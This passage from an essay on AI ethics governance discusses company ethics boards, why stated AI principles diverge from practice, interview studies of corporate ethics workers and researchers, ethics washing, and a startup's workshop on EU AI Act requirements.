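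Schuett and colleagues focus on catastrophic risks and do not measure which board design works best. They regard a board as an extra layer of protection but warn that other teams may check risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it. This could easily happen at a company like Google or Microsoft, where a product team may assume a project is safe once reviewers have approved it. Microsoft reduces this danger by making the product team do the testing itself.

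Some former members of Axon's board think better board design has limits. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned in 2022, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer who had worked with the board, objected to relying on companies to set up such boards at all. Their experience supports this view for the riskiest products, since Axon could replace its critics. A law can set some general limits, but legislators will rarely hear about a product as early as Axon's board did.

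### Access and secrecy

The strongest argument for reviewers inside a company is their access. Microsoft's reviewers can ask a team to change an agent months before launch, when outsiders may not know it exists. Company review committees also tend to have more money than university ones, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. They could therefore do much that university committees cannot, such as review a project several times as it develops.

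Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this work secret. Engineers may be less frank about a weakness if their comments will be published, and a description of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found that strict confidentiality agreements also limit what outside experts can contribute, and that secrecy has sometimes made university partners suspicious of a company's review.

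Axon's agreements show that a company can share confidential plans with outsiders and let them discuss those plans later. Other companies could do the same and also let board members describe abandoned products in general terms, so the public learns what a board prevented. For internal reviews, a company could report each year how many projects it approved without changes, changed, delayed or refused, with a few examples of each. An outside auditor could check the totals against the confidential files.

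Reviewers also need some protection from the managers whose projects they judge. A company could allow only its board of directors to dismiss the head of the review office. It could also require executives who overrule a reviewer to give the directors their reasons in writing. Executives would still have the final say on most products, but the directors would learn about serious objections before launch.

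## Why stated principles and practice diverge

Suppose a company that promises fairness in its principles sells schools a model that predicts which students will drop out. The model wrongly flags 45% of the Black students who go on to graduate, but only 12% of the white students who do. Perhaps nobody at the company had decided what "fairness" meant for such a model. An engineer may have noticed the difference but had no power to delay the launch. The team may never have thought to compare the groups. Or the company may have published its principles to impress customers and never intended to follow them.

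Researchers have offered each of these explanations for the gap between principles and practice. More than one can be true, but they call for different reforms. A clearer definition of fairness, for example, would help a company that is confused about what fairness means, but not one that is only pretending to care about it.

### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the four classic principles of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that this similarity was misleading, because principles in medicine depend on four conditions that AI development lacks.

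The first condition is a common aim. Doctors share the goal of promoting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and a private company's main duties are to its shareholders. Hospitals and the private companies that develop many new treatments also face financial pressures, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to profit, which suggests that the law matters more than the shared aim. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on designing chatbots as "digital fiduciaries", points out that lawyers and investment advisers have fiduciary duties too. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case hardly share a goal, so legislators could probably impose a similar duty on AI developers before the field agrees on a common aim. The duty would be a better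 fit for a chatbot that advises its user than for a model that predicts which students will drop out, because that model's developer works for the school and the person at risk is the student.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and doctors have since revised their standards many times, often after scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never meet the people their systems affect, and Mittelstadt cites evidence that such distance makes unethical conduct more likely. Without settled norms, developers agree on words such as "fairness" that reasonable people interpret differently. In a dropout model, fairness could mean the same false alarm rate for every racial group, or a red label that indicates the same risk whatever the student's race. These two definitions often conflict when groups drop out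 at different rates. In medicine, the Tuskegee study still began more than 80 years after the first code. Mittelstadt accepts that standards did not prevent such abuses, but says they gave people a basis for identifying them.

His third condition is a set of proven methods for applying principles. Doctors rarely reason from principles at the bedside, because ethics committees, professional boards and past cases have already turned those principles into policies. In 2019, AI developers had methods for discussing values during design, but mostly academics had tried them. Developers now have many more tools, including the impact assessments that Schiff and colleagues proposed as a link between principles and practice. They still lack good evidence that these tools work.

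The last condition, accountability, has changed most since 2019. Negligent doctors can be sued or lose their licence to practise, whereas programmers are not licensed. The newer laws in California and the European Union penalise companies, not individual developers. Mittelstadt would probably welcome this focus on companies, because he wanted AI ethics to address organisations and business models as well as individual conduct. He also recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police.

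The comparison with medicine offers reasons why principles might fail, but it does not measure how often they do. The most useful evidence Mittelstadt cites is a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour. It found that the existence of a code alone had no discernible effect on unethical conduct, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. McNamara's experiment with the ACM code fits this finding. The finding also implies that better wording would achieve little in a company that does not enforce its code.

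### Who can object, and at what cost

Interviews with people who do ethics work at companies help explain why enforcement is weak. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven worked on responsible AI as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and some of them did not know how to present this work in their performance reviews. Their employers measured success by revenue, clicks or customer retention, which would not show any harm the volunteers had prevented.

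Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some interviewees used the threat of bad press to raise concerns, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. Several said their own seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. One data scientist who lacked seniority saw ethical problems but struggled to get managers to discuss them.

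Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar problems in 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They identified three obstacles:

- **Launches.** Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted advice that might delay a release. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model.
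- **Metrics.** Companies wanted numerical proof that an ethical change was worthwhile. An intern had to show that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw anyone find evidence that strong.
- **Reorganisations.** Ethics workers relied on personal relationships, which companies kept breaking up. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

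Colleagues were usually friendly, but ethics workers had to persuade them one at a time. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams build a better product. This tactic is sensible when a harm also makes the product worse, but much less useful when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as a student whose school is satisfied with the model.

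People who raise ethical objections often face personal consequences. One man who had started his company's work on AI ethics left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches and had no protection if he did. Interviewees thought objecting was riskier for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel that they had to speak up.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what people feel able to say within a team. Sixteen people, from three company teams and one activist group, spent 90 minutes playing a card game in which they imagined how new technologies could go wrong. All but one then gave an interview comparing the game with ethics discussions in their ordinary work.

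At work, people often treated a concern as out of "scope" if no technical change to the product would solve it. When someone raised the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied that they had been told to use the models. Newer staff and those without an engineering background found it harder to object. One woman said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether the mistake was hers. Another participant felt free to talk during the game because "your boss isn't here", but members of a formal ethics team who played with their manager said they didn't censor themselves. Widder and colleagues thought the game was unlikely to change any product, though it might help employees find colleagues who share their concerns.

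These studies mostly record one side of the dispute. Managers might say that some of the advice they rejected was impractical or mistaken, and the interviews cannot show whether they would be right. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements. Still, people in different companies and years described much the same problems. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology companies about ethics teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

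### Researchers who expect someone else to check

Many university researchers also neglect the effects of their work, even though they have no product launch to protect. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, from doctoral students to full professors. Nine worked mainly in AI. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen their own research have some. But Do and colleagues found that none looked for such consequences proactively. Ten said they spent too little time considering them, and four said they spent none.

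The researchers usually thought about consequences when a form required it or after something had gone wrong. One doctoral student's team put a demonstration of its language system online, expecting few people to try it, but the public submitted more than a million examples designed to expose its faults. The student spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter, and the team eventually added a disclaimer.

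The researchers gave several reasons for not looking sooner. Some wrongly relied on their ethics committee to catch such effects. Others said their work was meant to help people, or was too obscure for anyone to misuse. None could say when a project would become important enough to examine. Some professors assumed students had learned to deal with these problems in ethics courses, while students assumed their supervisors would notice anything serious.

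Do and colleagues' finding that nobody was proactive seems slightly overstated. One student's supervisor had rejected a project idea at the outset because of its possible harmful uses, which is the sort of foresight they were looking for. But the decision depended on one supervisor's judgement, and they found no lab with a regular procedure for this.

Many interviewees wanted guidelines or a checklist. These would help a researcher who does not know where to start, but several tools for imagining harms already existed, including Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech. Do and colleagues also blame an academic culture that rewards speed and publications. In the study of resubmitted conference papers, most authors left the criticised methods unchanged, which supports this explanation.

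### How to test for ethics washing

Critics who accuse a company of ethics washing believe it never intended to change. Ali and colleagues quote a definition of the term as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". Outsiders can't observe this interest, and the company's employees may disagree about it. A more testable definition is that the company uses an ethical commitment to improve its reputation or discourage regulation, but makes the same decisions it would have made without the commitment.

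Advertisements and lobbying documents can provide evidence of the first part. For the second, researchers would need to compare the company's budgets, delayed launches and refused projects before and after the commitment, ideally alongside those of a similar company that made no commitment. The study of the White House commitments lacked such a comparison. The most informative cases are promises that would cost money to keep.

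Ali and colleagues use the idea of "decoupling" from research on organisations, which helps to separate deception from failure. If a company requires and advertises fairness tests that its teams routinely skip, it is reasonable to accuse it of ethics washing. Another company's teams may run every test and still sell a harmful product because the tests measure the wrong thing. That company needs better tests, and accusing it of fraud would not help it find them.

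The gap between stated principles and practice is older than AI. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* cites a study of the 1994 Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue. Most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics policies and codes, but they varied greatly in how far they put these into practice.

Critics can also accuse companies of ethics washing too freely, a mistake that the legal scholar Elettra Bietti called "ethics bashing" in 2020. Ali and colleagues think a simple story of ethics washing is misleading, because the staff they interviewed did sometimes change products. If critics dismiss every ethics team as a fraud, those staff lose outside support, and companies may decide it is safer to promise nothing.

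This worry is justified for employees, but it is a poor reason not to criticize their employers. Outside criticism gave Rakova's interviewees some leverage in meetings. Critics can avoid most of the damage by naming a particular promise and a particular decision, such as Google's removal of its list of banned applications, without discussing the staff's motives.

### Objections to the idea of a gap

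Ruster and Davis (2025) argue in *The Gaps that Never Were* that the word "gap" is part of the problem. It implies that principles and practice are separate, that people move in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes in the meantime. It also encourages people to look for ways to bridge the gap, and the field has produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks without solving the problem. In fieldwork with three startups, Ruster and Davis found that people's principles and practices shaped each other and changed with circumstances.

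In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank (2024) make the related objection that clear rules or hired ethics experts can reduce ethics to one more technical task. They would prefer organisations to support shared reflection that includes people with direct knowledge of the problem. Ruster's review of the literature reaches a similar conclusion about tools. A toolkit for finding bias in data addresses few of the barriers to putting principles into practice, which include engineers' belief that technology is neutral, their lack of power, the division of work into separate modules, and company culture.

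The criticism of toolkits is persuasive, and the conference statements and unused cards support it. It is less clear that the metaphor led people to make toolkits, since a toolkit is also easier to publish or sell than a change in who controls a launch. The three startups were already working on their principles, so one would most expect principles and practice to develop together there. The idea of a gap is also still useful when a promise is specific. If a company promises to publish a risk rating for each model and then doesn't, people need a way to say so, and a company that rewrote its principles after every breach would leave no gap to point to.

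### How concerns disappear during development

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, offer a more detailed alternative. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking, in fields such as law enforcement, research, business and support for survivors. Nearly everyone in this field wants to prevent exploitation, so a lack of commitment is an unlikely explanation for their differences. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which an ethical concern can survive or disappear:

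| Point | How the concern disappears | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nobody recognises it | An investigator had almost nothing to say when asked if the data could lead to racial profiling | Involve affected people in defining the problem |
| Judging | Another priority outweighs it | An intelligence specialist put detecting exploitation far ahead of privacy | Record the trade-off, the reasons and who decided |
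| Acting | People lack the means to act, or leave it to others | A researcher wanted to spend time with future users but had no money or contacts | Provide time and authority, and make responsibilities clear |
| Building in | The finished system loses it or does not last | Tools lapsed after staff left | Pay for maintenance and review what the team left out |

Some concerns did shape the product's design. One organisation built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so it has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. Another team left photographs out of a tool for workers, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great. An auditor who examined only the data these systems hold could easily miss both decisions.

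The interviews also show how people with the same goal can disagree about what is ethical. An investigator sees linking records as a way to find victims, while the chatbot's developers worry that a traceable record could endanger a victim. Giving either side more authority would settle the dispute without resolving the other's concern. Technical choices such as whether to link records are therefore also ethical choices.

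Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and did not observe the systems in use. They also did not interview survivors or workers, though they want developers to take these groups' knowledge more seriously. Their four points are more useful for diagnosing a problem than for predicting one, because almost any failure would fit somewhere in the table. But a team that knows where it dropped a concern is less likely to order ethics training when it needs a maintenance budget.

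### What each explanation predicts

The explanations become easier to compare when they have to predict which reforms would work:

| If the main cause is... | This should help | This should disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Vague principles without duties | Specific rules with penalties | Another set of principles |
| Incentives and lack of authority | Reviewers who can delay a launch; credit for ethics work in promotions | Training for staff who cannot act on it |
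| Researchers' habits | Routine questions at the start of a project | A form to fill in at the end |
| Ethics washing | Outside inspection and penalties | A board that the company can overrule |
| Concerns lost during development | A different remedy at each point | One toolkit for every project |

Very few researchers have tried a reform inside a company and reported the results. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) did so at a startup that makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The startup's products do not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare for stricter requirements.

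Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes comparing their current work with these requirements, suggesting ways to meet them, and ranking the suggestions by effort and likely impact. The company then made a 12-month plan and entered the tasks in the system that developers use for their ordinary work.

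The staff welcomed some requirements, such as automatically logging what the system does, because logs would also help them trace errors that customers reported. They found that they already met others, such as telling users when they are dealing with AI. But they saw little value in formal risk management, data governance and technical documentation, and ranked all three as high effort and low impact. Developers said documentation would have "negligible" benefit beyond compliance.

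Habits mattered here, since a short discussion was enough for people to notice connections they had missed. One participant said afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". Incentives mattered too. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and money, and the team was keenest on the requirements that made its own work easier. The law also mattered, because without the Act there would have been no list of requirements to discuss.

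The results are encouraging but limited. The participants answered a survey for a colleague, although an outside facilitator helped run the workshop and took independent notes. The study had no comparison group, and the company already wanted better logging, so it might have installed the same software anyway. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos do not know whether the change in attitude will last.

The requirements the team ranked lowest are often the ones that protect outsiders. A developer who built a model that predicts student dropout may gain little from documenting its training data, but a school or a journalist may need that document to find out why the model flags so many Black students. At the end of its 12-month plan, the startup could check how well the team carried out the tasks it considered a waste of time. If that work is superficial or unfinished while the logging works well, the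 company will need someone with the authority to hold back a release until the tasks are done.
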